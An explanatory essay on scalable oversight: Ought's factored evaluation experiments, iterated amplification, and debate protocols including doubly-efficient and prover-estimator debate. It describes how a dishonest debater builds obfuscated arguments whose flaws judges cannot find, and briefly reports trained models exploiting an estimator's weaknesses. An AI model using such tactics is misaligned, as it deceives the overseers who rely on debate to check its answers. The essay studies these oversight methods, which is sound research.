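Ought had some reason to hope for smaller trees when it switched to factored evaluation, in which isolated workers judge experts' answers instead of producing their own. Every fact in an answer the workers produce has to come from some leaf of the tree. In factored evaluation, experts outside the tree have already done the research, and a judge needs only enough subquestions to tell which of two answers is better.

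Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, an edited talk from 2019, uses the example of someone choosing between laser eye surgery and glasses. One expert says the risks outweigh the benefits, and another says the surgery pays for itself within ten years. A judge who can't tell which expert is right can ask what factors matter, how the two options compare on those factors, and what to decide given the comparison. If the experts disagree about the factors, another judge can ask which ones the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss and which ones the latest clinical trial mentions. Anyone can answer those two questions by reading the posts and the trial. That makes six questions, counting the original one, and no judge has had to research eye surgery from scratch.

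But the answers to the subquestions also come from experts the judge has no reason to trust. Someone has to judge those answers too, so the tree can still branch at every level.

### Up to six questions for each judge

In Ought's experiments, a typical root question was what a reviewer for the music website Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, or about 110 words, far less than the full review. Two experts who could read the whole review each gave an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to pass off a plausible wrong answer as correct. Neither could misquote the review or lie about where a quote appeared in it.

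The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing an answer. Both experts answered each question, again one honestly and one maliciously, and a different judge chose between their answers under the same rules. A branch ended when a judge chose without asking anything.

If every judge asks all six questions down to depth 3, the tree has 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 questions. Each needs one judgment and two expert answers, so there are 259 judgments and 518 answers. At depth 4, there are 1,555 judgments. If judges ask only three questions each, depth 3 takes just 40 judgments, so the total depends heavily on how many questions a judge needs to recognize a wrong answer. The malicious expert presumably tries to increase that number.

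### A tree that didn't finish in two months

By October 2019, Ought had concluded that trees get "excessively large" by default in factored evaluation as well. In one extreme example, 22 participants completed 195 assignments on a tree with 42 subquestions, and after more than two months the judge at the root still hadn't chosen an answer.

Ought reports only the total number of subquestions, which is 42. A full tree of depth 2 with six subquestions per question would have the same total, but this may be a coincidence, since the real tree could have been deeper and less regular. Either way, 42 is a small number for a tree that 22 people worked on.

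There were 43 questions, including the root, and 195 assignments, or about 4.5 per question. This is roughly what the rules imply if an assignment is one turn by one participant. Two experts must answer each question and a judge must review it, which makes 129 assignments. If judges ask their questions one at a time, each of the 42 subquestions also requires another turn from the judge who asked it, bringing the total to 171. The remaining 24 could be extra turns for the experts or repeated work. Counting only questions therefore understates the labor by a factor of four or five.

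Most of the two months was probably waiting time. The tree received about three assignments a day, while Ought had more than 60 participants working over 150 hours a week in total. If the program was that large throughout the two months, it supplied about 1,300 hours of labor, of which this tree used fewer than 100 at half an hour per assignment. But the average participant worked only about two and a half hours a week, so a question could easily wait days for someone suitable. A judge who asks six questions in sequence waits six times, as does every judge lower in the tree.

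The example shows that having experts supply the answers doesn't by itself keep a tree small enough to finish. It doesn't show how large the trees usually were, or how their size changed with question difficulty. Ought picked it because it was extreme. A better questioning strategy might also have finished the same tree quickly. Ought had hoped that participants would discover good strategies by playing to win, but many of the strategies they tried worked only for the specific rules of the game or for Pitchfork reviews.

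### Voting and following one path

Ought responded to the problems in these experiments with two changes, one that raises the cost and one that lowers it. The first was to give the same subtask to several people and have them vote, so that the malicious expert couldn't win just because one person misread something. With three judges per question, the 259 judgments at depth 3 become 777 if the judges share one set of subquestions. If each judge asks six of their own, every question leads to 18 others, and the total is 18,525.

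The second change was a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree on a single path down the tree, and everywhere else one of them yields to the other's answer. Judges then decide only the questions on that path. At depth 3, this takes 4 judgments instead of 259, and at depth 10 it takes 11 instead of about 73 million. The experts still have to answer the subquestions that branch off the path, at most five per level.

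Debate relies on the same idea, and it works only if the path leads to the flaw in the wrong answer. If only one of the 216 questions at the bottom of a depth-3 tree exposes the flaw, a random path has a 1 in 216 chance of reaching it. The malicious expert would rather explore a harmless branch, so the honest expert has to know where the flaw is and insist on going there. Some wrong answers may contain several small flaws instead of one large one. For example, the malicious expert could make a lukewarm review sound enthusiastic by slightly exaggerating six separate points, and a judge who follows any one of them would find only a slight exaggeration.

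Ought introduced the rule because it couldn't tell whether a strategy led to the right answer unless the tree finished. The rule makes trees finish, but it leaves the size of the full tree unmeasured, as the oracles did in the earlier reading-comprehension sessions.

### Arguments with one to five steps

Ought also decided to develop strategies in-house and test them on smaller trees. One existing strategy was to have the experts write out a complete argument first and then to check it, which fixes the size of the tree before any judge starts work. The study Ought published in January 2020 worked similarly.

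In each trial, an expert read a movie review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The claim could be true or false, but the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step. Judges saw one step at a time and estimated the probability that it held. For instance, a judge might see the main claim with its subclaims and have to assume that the subclaims were true.

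Ought compared three versions of each argument. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotes, as a single step. At depth 2, the argument had subclaims and averaged 4.2 steps, and Ought accepted the claim only if every step passed. For each depth, the results below use the best-performing settings for combining judgments, chosen from those where at least 80% of accepted claims were correct.

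| Depth | Judgments per argument | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 17 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 7 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 32 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The depth-2 arguments took about four and a half times as many judgments as the depth-1 arguments, but judges got 34 of 49 right at depth 2 and 33 of 51 at depth 1. Ought says its results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly. Some depth-2 judges could also read up to 600 characters, compared with 400 at depth 1, so even the small gain may not come from the extra steps.

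The judging also took much longer than reading the review would have. At 90 seconds per judgment, which is only a guess, 32 judgments take 48 minutes. One person could probably read a 5,000-character review and judge the claim in about five minutes, so the overhead factor is around 10, not counting the two experts' labor.

These accuracy figures are probably optimistic too. Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, and its employees wrote the claims with instructions to pick ones that suited depth-2 arguments. With three other settings, accuracy at depth 2 was 67%, 59% and 55%. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time.

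### What disagreement costs in a larger tree

The settings mattered so much because judges often disagreed about the same step. At depth 2, the best setting in the table rejected a step if roughly the lowest of its judgments was below 23%, so one skeptical judge could be enough to reject the whole argument. This setting caught nearly all the false claims but also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

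A rule like this rejects a larger share of true claims as trees grow. If steps pass independently, accepting 10 of 24 true claims with an average of 4.2 steps each implies that each step had about an 81% chance of passing. At that rate, a true claim whose argument has 43 steps, the number of questions in the unfinished tree, would be accepted about once in 8,000 tries.

Majority voting tolerates more mistakes, but it needs more judges per step as the number of steps increases. The table gives the approximate number of judgments needed for an 80% chance that the majority is right at every step, assuming judges make mistakes independently.

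| Steps | Judges per step if each is right 80% of the time | Total judgments | Judges per step if each is right 60% of the time | Total judgments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 7 | 28 | 62 | 250 |
| 43 | 15 | 645 | 158 | 6,800 |
| 259 | 23 | 5,957 | 236 | 61,000 |

The number of judges per step rises slowly, so voting doesn't change the tree's basic growth. The reliability of individual judges matters more. At every size in the table, judges who are right 60% of the time require about ten times as much work as judges who are right 80% of the time.

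It is optimistic to assume that judges make mistakes independently. Ought examined nine false claims that passed at one setting and found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight. In another case, the claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and it was supported by quotes in which the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the clues were scattered through the review and didn't fit into a 200-character rebuttal. A hundred judges reading the same quotes would probably make the same mistake, so extra votes wouldn't help much.

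Deeper trees might help, and Ought proposed them for a different kind of error, in which judges reject true claims. Judges made this error twelve times at the same setting, and in six of those cases the evidence was too ambiguous or indirect to fit into a small argument. For example, a review can spend two paragraphs showing that a film is avant-garde without saying so.

Whether a deeper tree needs fewer judgments depends on how much easier its steps are. The four-step argument needs about 250 judgments when judges are right 60% of the time. If it is split into 43 steps and judges are right 80% of the time on each, the total rises to 645. If they are right 95% of the time, five judges per step are enough, and the total falls to 215. If the new steps are no easier than the old ones, the total rises to about 6,800. The 2020 study doesn't show which of these cases is realistic, because its depth-2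 arguments had only about four steps, many of them still complex. Ought wanted to try depth-5 trees and claims about whole collections of books.

### No further measurements

Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019. A commenter on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) found the results inconclusive and asked whether this was the final update. It seems to have been the last one on human experiments. No later report on them appears on Ought's *Updates* page or in the list of factored cognition resources that Ought kept until at least September 2022. The unfinished tree is therefore the only one from the factored evaluation game for which Ought reported a size, and there is no series of trees from easier to harder questions.

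Ought moved on partly because of cost. Its *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020), which introduced the forecasting tool Elicit, says that "human work is too expensive" for the scale of reasoning Ought wanted to reach, and still counts factored evaluation among the "yet unproven" approaches. In 2022, Ought added that when an experiment failed, it was hard to know whether the mechanism was at fault or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. Its findings had seemed brittle and highly dependent on the choice of task.

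Ought controlled the size of the tree differently in its later work with language models. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), a human developer designs most of the decomposition in advance, rather than leaving each worker to decide what to ask. The developer starts with a trivial decomposition, compares its answers with known good ones, and looks for the subtasks that failed. The developer then splits or otherwise adjusts only those subtasks and tests the whole program again.

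## Iterated amplification on algorithmic problems

In Ought's experiments, people had to work through most of a tree before anyone could answer its root question. Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues tested on five toy problems in 2018, replaces most of that work with training. It splits each training question only once, so it never expands the deeper levels of the tree.

### One split per training question

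The method trains two models. One learns to answer questions. The other learns to imitate the person who splits them, so that this person doesn't have to take part in every training step. Four processes run at the same time:

1. The person takes a sampled question and asks subquestions, the answering model answers them, and the person combines the answers. The system records each of the person's decisions.
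2. The imitator trains on these records.
3. The imitator takes over the person's role and works through many more sampled questions with the answering model.
4. The answering model trains to give the imitator's final answers directly, without any subquestions.

The answering model starts out guessing at random, so the first correct answers are to questions that can be solved without its help. Once it has learned to answer those, it can help with slightly harder questions by answering their subquestions.

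Suppose the model has learned to answer exactly as the person would alone, and that it copies every later answer perfectly. Each further round then adds a level, so after ten rounds its answers match those of a tree of depth 10. With three subquestions per question, that tree has 88,573 workspaces, even though no training question had more than three subquestions. In this sense the model approximates "an exponentially large team" of copies of the person. With no limit on the number of rounds, it would approach HCH.

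### Trees that never had to run

Each toy problem has a context, such as a permutation or a graph, and questions about it. A hand-written procedure replaces the person. It can look up simple facts in the context, and these lookups are always correct.

In the permutation problem, the hardest question is where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is applied 63 times. The procedure splits this into two subquestions, where the item is after 31 shuffles and where an item starting from that position is after 31 more, and then looks up the last shuffle. Splitting every subquestion the same way, through 15 and 7 shuffles down to 3, gives a tree of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 questions. The bottom 16 need three lookups each and the other 15 need one each, for a total of 63, the same number needed to follow the item one shuffle at a time. The tree doesn't save time either, because the second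 half can't start until the first half is finished. During training, the same question takes two subquestions and one lookup.

In the earlier wildcard problem, a worker adds up a function's values over all strings that match a pattern. The 127-node tree for six stars has 63 sums and 64 lookups. During training, the procedure requests only two smaller sums and adds them.

In the variable problem, a full tree repeats questions about the same variables unless it stores their values, as in the earlier example with 64 variables. Amplification doesn't store answers, but the answering model processes the context once and reuses the result for every question and subquestion about it. Christiano and colleagues found that this made training about ten times faster.

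For shortest paths in a graph, the full tree of subquestions would never end, because the procedure finds the first step from one point toward another by asking the model for that same first step. It then gets a second candidate, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbor, and keeps the better one based on distances that the model also supplies. The model can still learn from this, because the combined answer only has to be slightly better than the model's current one.

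### Expert time and computation

Learning to split these questions took far fewer examples than learning to answer them. The table shows how many queries to the hand-written procedure the experiments used, and how long a person would take to answer them at 90 seconds each.

| Task | Queries | Hours at 90 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluating variables | 6,000 | 150 |
| Powers of a permutation | 7,000 | 175 |
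| Wildcard sums | 10,000 | 250 |
| Finding the label of a connected group of points | 20,000 | 500 |
| Shortest paths | 24,000 | 600 |

Supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples labeled with correct answers. At 90 seconds per label, 20 million labels would take a person 500,000 hours. Iterated amplification probably saves less human time outside toy problems. The procedures for these problems each follow a few fixed rules, and Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more queries.

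Amplification uses about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning. Each training answer takes 3 to 10 calls to each of the two models, and the answering model then trains on that answer about ten times, so producing the answers takes roughly as much computation as training on them. Amplification also needed modestly more training steps.

Training runs lasted 100,000 to 200,000 batches, and by the end each batch had 50 contexts with 64 or 128 questions each. If all batches had been that large, a run would have used 32 to 128 million separate answers and between about 100 million and 1.3 billion calls to the answering model. The real totals were lower because early batches were smaller. Running the permutation tree takes only 31 questions, so answering a single permutation question with the tree takes far less computation than training a model to do it. Training saves computation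 if there are millions of questions to answer, or if the trees are enormous, since a tree with two subquestions per question passes a billion questions at depth 29.

### Coverage and errors

The model can only help with subquestions it has learned to answer, so the training questions have to include every kind of subquestion that the splitting procedure produces. In the permutation problem, a fifth of the training questions came from each of five ranges: 2–3 shuffles, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63. A developer interested only in the last range would still use four-fifths of the training questions on the others. This overhead is modest because it grows with the number of levels rather than the number of workspaces.

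Coverage is harder for open-ended questions, because nobody has a list of the subquestions in advance. The earlier transit comparison leads to questions about interest rates and social consequences, so a model trained only on transport wouldn't be much help. Christiano and colleagues leave the choice of a suitable set of questions to the system's designer.

The model also has to learn the levels roughly in order. In the permutation problem, accuracy on two or three shuffles quickly approached 100%, since those questions need only lookups. Accuracy on each higher range rose later, and 32–63 shuffles came last. At every depth, the model was less accurate than the amplified process it was copying. That process was in turn slightly less accurate than the model had been one level down, because it needed several correct answers at once. The experiments also increased the size of the problems from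 8 to 64 as the model improved, and accuracy dropped at each increase. (Supervised learning needed the same gradual increase in size, so this isn't a special cost of amplification.)

These small losses can add up. Suppose the model copies the amplified answer correctly 99% of the time, and any wrong subanswer makes the final answer wrong. At the bottom level, the model is right 99% of the time. One level up, it needs two correct subanswers and a correct copy, so it is right 0.99³, or about 97%, of the time. For the 63rd power, it is right 0.99³¹, or 73%, of the time, where the exponent is the number of questions in the full tree. With ten levels instead of five, the exponent would be 1,023 and the model would almost never be right. To be right 90% of the time, it would need a copying error rate of about 1 in 10,000.

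Under these assumptions, a larger tree requires a more accurate model. Real errors may compound less severely, because a model that learns the general rule can ignore scattered mistakes in its training answers. This seems to have happened to some extent in the toy problems, where models trained by amplification learned almost as quickly as models trained on correct answers. But the rules in those problems were simple and exact, and a model is less likely to find a rule behind a set of judgments about transit.

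### When distillation removes the exponential cost

After training, the model answers the hardest question with about as much computation as the easiest, however large the tree would have been. This can work only if the answer can be computed in far fewer steps than running the tree would take. Christiano and colleagues note that the trained model may solve a task in a totally different way from the decomposition that produced its training data.

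In the wildcard problem, a shortcut exists when few strings have nonzero values. Decomposing a pattern with 30 stars produces a tree of about 2.1 billion nodes. But the context lists only the strings with nonzero values, so if there are 64 of them, the model can check which ones match the pattern and add up their values. In this case, the exponential work comes from the decomposition, and distillation can remove it. If nearly all of the billion or so matching strings have nonzero values, the context itself has about a billion entries and this shortcut doesn't help.

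*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical result for a close relative of the permutation problem, in which k shuffles given in the input alternate with k hidden shuffles that the model has to learn. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can express the answer in log₂ k + 1 layers, or seven layers for k = 64. Each layer after the first doubles the number of steps covered, for all starting positions at once. However, the network has to be wide. With 64 items, the paper's construction stores 36,864 numbers for each of 4,096 input positions.

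A network that can express the answer may still be unable to learn it. Wang and colleagues prove that if the training data contain only the hardest questions, a broad class of learning methods, often used as a stand-in for gradient descent, needs either a number of examples or an amount of computation that grows exponentially with k. If the data also include easier questions with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on shuffles of each kind, the examples and computation needed grow only polynomially. This helps amplification, which already produces training answers for the easier levels. But the proof assumes that those answers are correct, and in amplification they come from the model, which makes mistakes.

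Other problems may have no shortcut. In the 64-move game from earlier, a model might learn good rules of thumb about which positions are winning, as chess programs do, but a network of practical size may be unable to match the full tree in every position. Hubinger thinks the model must compress what the amplified process does, because otherwise this training method couldn't compete with alternatives. We don't know whether such compression is possible for open-ended questions, and the 2018 experiments can't settle it because their questions were small and came with hand-written decompositions.

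### Language models trained on their own steps

Later experiments with language models provide better evidence about errors than about exponential savings. In the experiment closest to amplification, Zhang and Parkes (2023) trained a model to add long numbers (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*). The model removes the last digit from each number to get a slightly shorter addition, and then learns to give the full answer directly. To produce one training answer, it simplifies the problem five times, guesses the result after each step, and takes a majority vote. It then repeats this with the two numbers swapped, and the system discards the problem if the answers differ. This takes about 20 calls per problem.

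After training on correct answers for numbers of up to 6 digits, the model learned to add 29-digit numbers with at least 98% accuracy. Accumulated errors then ended the training, with accuracy falling to 52% at 32 digits and 2% at 34. Zhang and Parkes call the method "highly compute inefficient". Each addition leads to only one shorter addition, so the full decomposition of a 29-digit addition is a chain of about 29 steps, and the method had no exponential cost to remove.

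Checking answers before training on them makes a large difference. In Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, small models attempt problems slightly harder than those they have learned and train on their own answers, without splitting the problems into parts. For addition with the digits in reverse order, each extra digit took 50,000 new answers, so going from 16 digits to 100 took about 4.2 million. Multiplication was harder, and without filtering, accuracy on 6-digit by 6-digit problems was only 13.7% after seven rounds. Lee and colleagues then trained five models and kept an answer only if at least four agreed, which raised the accuracy of the training answers for 5-by-6-digit problems from 31% to 93.3%. Together with a filter for answers that were too short, this took the models to 9-by-9-digit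 multiplication by round 31, but it required training and running five models instead of one.

Models can also generate their own easier problems. In *LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025), a model writes progressively simpler variants of difficult integrals and practices on them. This raised one small model's accuracy on undergraduate-level integrals from 1% to 82%. A second method, which trains on variants of the test problems themselves, raised another model's score on a qualifying exam for an integration contest from 73% to 90%. This second method brings back some of the computation that distillation is supposed to remove, because the model has to train again for new test problems.

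*Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of decomposition on harder mathematics. For each training problem, the model writes four sets of at least three subproblems, then eight full solutions for each set, for a total of 36 generations per problem and roughly 5.5 million over the main training run of the paper's stronger model. The training rewards solutions that reach the known correct answer, so it wouldn't work for a question without one, such as which transit design is better. The model also solves all the subproblems and the original problem in a single generation, whereas workers in factored cognition see only their own piece.

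On four sets of contest problems, this model averaged 46.1% on a single attempt, compared with 37.5% for the same model after similar training in ordinary step-by-step reasoning. That difference overstates the benefit, because the model had scored 42.7% before either kind of training. In separate training on only the hardest problems, with longer solutions allowed and 32 solutions per problem for both methods, the model scored 51.3%, compared with 49.9% for ordinary reasoning. The advantage was larger when the model had 32 attempts at each problem, with scores of 81.6% and 76.9%.

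The model trained on only the hardest problems also often ignored its own decomposition, and only 42.6% of its solutions explicitly worked through the subproblems one by one. When Liang and colleagues rewarded only solutions that did so, this share rose to 92.1%, but single-attempt accuracy fell from 51.3% to 45.2%. This fits the earlier suggestion that a trained model may do better by finding its own route to the answer.

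All these decompositions are one level deep. Decomposing every subproblem in the same way would add at least 12 × 36 = 432 generations per problem, bringing the total to at least 468, and each further level would add at least 12 times as many generations as the level before it. Amplification would avoid this growth by letting the model answer the subproblems directly. But the subproblems have no known correct answers, so developers would need some other way to keep the model's mistakes out of the next round of training.

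## Debate as a way to check only one path

Amplification avoids building the full tree by training a model on one split at a time, while debate follows a single path through the tree, as in Ought's Most Interesting Branch rule. Two models give competing answers to a question and argue in front of a human judge. When one model supports a claim with several subclaims, the other picks the subclaim it disputes, and they then argue only about that one. The debate ends when they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to settle, and the model that was right about that claim wins.

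In the earlier three-way tree of depth 10, a path from the root to a leaf contains 11 of the 88,573 claims. At 90 seconds per claim, a person could judge the path in 16.5 minutes, compared with 2,214 hours for the whole tree. An eleventh level would add 177,147 claims to the tree and one to the path.

The judge's verdicts are a training signal. A model that loses whenever its opponent exposes a false subclaim should learn to give answers that don't depend on false subclaims. In the original proposal, *AI safety via debate*, the trained model can then answer questions without a debate. Another model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts, so people have to judge only some of the training debates.

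### What the debaters have to know

One example in the 2018 proposal is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are really 172. She also has to say how many are below 512. If she gives the correct number, 97, her total implies that there are 76 in the upper half. Bob knows there are only 75, so he sends the debate to that half, and Alice has to divide it again. After ten halvings, a single number remains, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

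Bob can win because he knows how many primes each half contains. If the numbers have up to 200 binary digits, the debate takes 200 halvings, but counting the primes takes roughly 2^100 steps, or about 10^30, with the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite. Their general proof that debate reaches PSPACE also doesn't limit the debaters' work, because it gives them unlimited computing power. In the worst case, the debaters have to do the exponential computation that the judge avoids.

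Real models have limited computing power. The hope was that they would learn shortcuts for assessing a huge tree without working through it, and that debate would let them unpack just enough of their reasoning for a person to check. The 2018 experiment didn't test this, because its debaters could see all the information they needed, a whole image of a handwritten digit. They chose which pixels to show to a judge, a small image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

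### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems, such as one about a ball on a string. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had missed at least one easy physics question, so they couldn't simply work out the answers themselves. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument for a false answer in which neither side could find the mistake, though both knew there was one. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

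A debater can defend a false claim F by picking a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true and that neither side can settle, then claiming both that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is wrong, but the opponent can't tell which. The debater can defend each of them with two more claims in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims at the bottom of the tree and only one is false, so an honest opponent can say only that any particular claim is 99.9% likely to be true.

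A similar problem arises with large numbers, because a quick test can show that a number has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can then make two claims about a 617-digit number: that it has no factor below some value X, and that it has none above X. An opponent who could reliably say which claim is false would be close to factoring the number, which can be practically impossible. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, since the judge might learn that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart from honest ones.

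Honest arguments can also be long, and one wrong step can make them fail. Barnes and Christiano drew two partial trees of honest arguments about physics questions. Each had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. In the leaves, the two debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points (nearly 100% versus 96%). To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step, which Barnes and Christiano consider "probably unreasonable".

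These small differences matter because the probabilities of the steps multiply. Thirty independent steps that are each 99% likely to hold have a 74% chance of all holding. At 96% each, the chance is 29%. With 60 steps, which is closer to the size of the complete trees, the chances are 55% and 9%. A judge who can't reliably distinguish 96% from 99% therefore can't tell whether the conclusion is probably true.

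Checking steps at random doesn't help much either. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, 100 random checks find it 10% of the time. A 90% chance of finding it takes 900 checks, or 22.5 hours of labor at 90 seconds each. Finding an error would be much easier if the argument could fail only when many steps were wrong. With 50 wrong steps in 1,000, about 45 checks are enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one.

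### How large an argument training can support

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might let people verify arguments too large for them to understand unaided, but that those arguments "may still have to be small relative to the computation used during training". Suppose developers can run a million training debates, each following a random path through an argument with one hidden flaw. If each claim has three subclaims and the depth is 10, each argument has 59,049 leaves, so about 17 debates would reach a flaw. At depth 20, each argument has nearly 3.5 billion leaves, and the chance that even one debate reaches a flaw is about 0.03%. The dishonest model would almost never lose because of a flaw, so training would do little to change its behavior.

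If developers have the resources to check enough steps to find the flaw, they may not need debate. Barnes and Christiano point out that both debaters could write out their entire arguments and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them.

They think amplification may have the same limit. Its equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition with subquestions that the model can't answer. To decide whether a large number is prime, a worker might split the possible factors into ranges and ask whether each range contains a factor. The model can't tell, but "no" is right for nearly every range, so it may learn to answer "no" each time. If the number is composite, the combined answer is then wrong. A person looking at the tree of subquestions would see sensible splits and almost entirely correct answers, and couldn't distinguish it from a good tree without expanding all of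 it.

It is less clear how common the problem is outside these experiments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, obfuscated arguments were possible for all the physics questions they had studied, but they give no success rate and hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. One commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. That might work when the signs of obfuscation are easy to explain. But an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and a feeling that an approach is messy is hard to defend one step at a time.

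### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids hidden flaws by requiring a complete argument. One model writes out every step, the other disputes one step, and the human checks only that step. For an argument of T steps, the honest side must do work proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. When human judgments are always consistent, the number of questions put to the human does not grow with T.

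Reading the argument also takes the judge very little effort. *Debate is efficient with your time* analyzes a similar procedure for computations made of simple logical operations. For a computation with about a million operations, the judge inspects at most 23 bits. Twenty of them locate the disputed operation, and the other three give its inputs and output.

Debate doesn't make the tree smaller. If each of the 88,573 claims in the depth-10 tree is one step, T log T is about 1.5 million, ignoring constants. At depth 20, the model would have to write out more than five billion steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also propose running the debate after training, without human judges, and accepting an answer only if the second model raises no objection. Each new question then requires another full argument.

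The protocol blocks obfuscation by requiring a model that asserts a range contains no factors to break the assertion into steps a person could check. For a 617-digit number, there would be far too many steps to write down. The same requirement can exclude true answers, because a model might quickly recognize the right answer from patterns in its training data when an argument a person could follow would be too long to produce. The proof also assumes that the models can predict human judgments very accurately.

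Another difficulty is that people's judgments vary. Suppose a model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because it estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the other model objects, the judge has to ask many people and see whether about three quarters agree. The number of judgments then grows with K², where K limits how much the final result can change when the probability of each judgment changes slightly. If 30 steps must all hold, K can be as high as 30, so K² is 900 and the bound doesn't guarantee that debate needs fewer judgments than checking every step.

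The number of judgments can be constant but still large. With K = 1, the formula in the 2023 protocol requires roughly 20 million samples of the disputed judgment. The formula's constants were chosen to make the proof work, and a practical version would presumably use far fewer samples, but the theorem doesn't establish how many.

### Putting probabilities on subclaims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer protocol that again follows one path without writing out the whole argument. One model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this at each level until a human judges the last claim.

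The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. If one of three subclaims is false and neither model knows which, the estimator can give each a one-third chance of being false. The prover can't profit from this, because it earns a reward only for showing that a probability is off in a particular direction. If the prover keeps hiding the flaw in the same way, the chance that the flaw lies on the chosen path falls to one in nine after two levels and one in 59,049 after ten. If the estimator unfairly lowers the probabilities of an honest prover's claims, the prover can follow the worst estimate down until the human judgment exposes the error. The rewards increase at each level so that the final gain outweighs earlier losses.

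An honest prover can win only if its arguments are stable, meaning that if the estimator shifts the probability of every subclaim by a small amount, the probability of the conclusion shifts by at most ρ times that amount. When a claim needs all three of its subclaims, ρ is 3, because lowering each subclaim's probability by 1 percentage point can lower the conclusion's by 3. When any two are enough and all three are true, ρ is 1.5. The prover must also be able to answer every subclaim it uses.

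Stability has a large effect on the work required. With q subclaims per claim and depth d, simple recursive debate along random paths needs about q^d debates before one exposes a hidden flaw. The new protocol needs on the order of ρ^d debates to give a useful training signal, each with one human judgment at the end. The table applies these estimates to q = 3 and d = 10, ignoring constants. The last column gives the ρ-dependent part of the bound on model calls per debate, when the estimator is accurate enough for the main guarantee.

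| How the subclaims support a true claim | ρ | Debates for a useful signal, ρ^10 | Factor in model calls per debate, ρ^22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any two are enough, and all three are true | 1.5 | 58 | 7,482 |
| Any two are enough, and only two are true | 2 | 1,024 | 4.2 million |
| All three are needed | 3 | 59,049 | 31 billion |

Human labor falls sharply in the first two rows. Each extra level multiplies the model calls in the last column by ρ², which is 2.25 in the first row and 4 in the second, while the whole tree triples in size. On these bounds, only the first kind of argument eventually needs fewer model calls than expanding the whole tree. The bounds may be far from what a real system would need.

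The number of subclaims, q, also has to be small, because the bound on model calls includes a factor of 2^(3q). This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do, which gives a ρ of 4. But if there are hundreds of studies, the prover can't list them all as subclaims of one claim. It would have to arrange them in small groups, and the new arrangement would have to be stable too.

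If the prover has no stable argument, the protocol rejects its answer even when the answer is true. An honest estimator can still defeat false arguments on average, with only moderately more work than the prover when q is small and the required accuracy is fixed. Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful without making it less safe. Mathematical proofs are an obvious problem, since one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and using their protocol for the rest. (Their first version defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem. They corrected it in a July 2026 revision.)

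### Tests with language models

Neither theory paper includes experiments with language models. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras used a computer proof checker to verify a version of their result for inconsistent judgments, but there seems to be no published test of their complete protocol with real models. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends the theory to protocols that use one model instead of two debaters.

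In at least one test of the prover–estimator protocol, reported in *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), the trained models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no useful information. A good estimator exists in theory, but constructing it as the proof does requires the true answers, so the construction can't be used on questions whose answers are unknown. Ordinary training has to find a good estimator some other way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, and one failed attempt doesn't rule out that a better training method would work.

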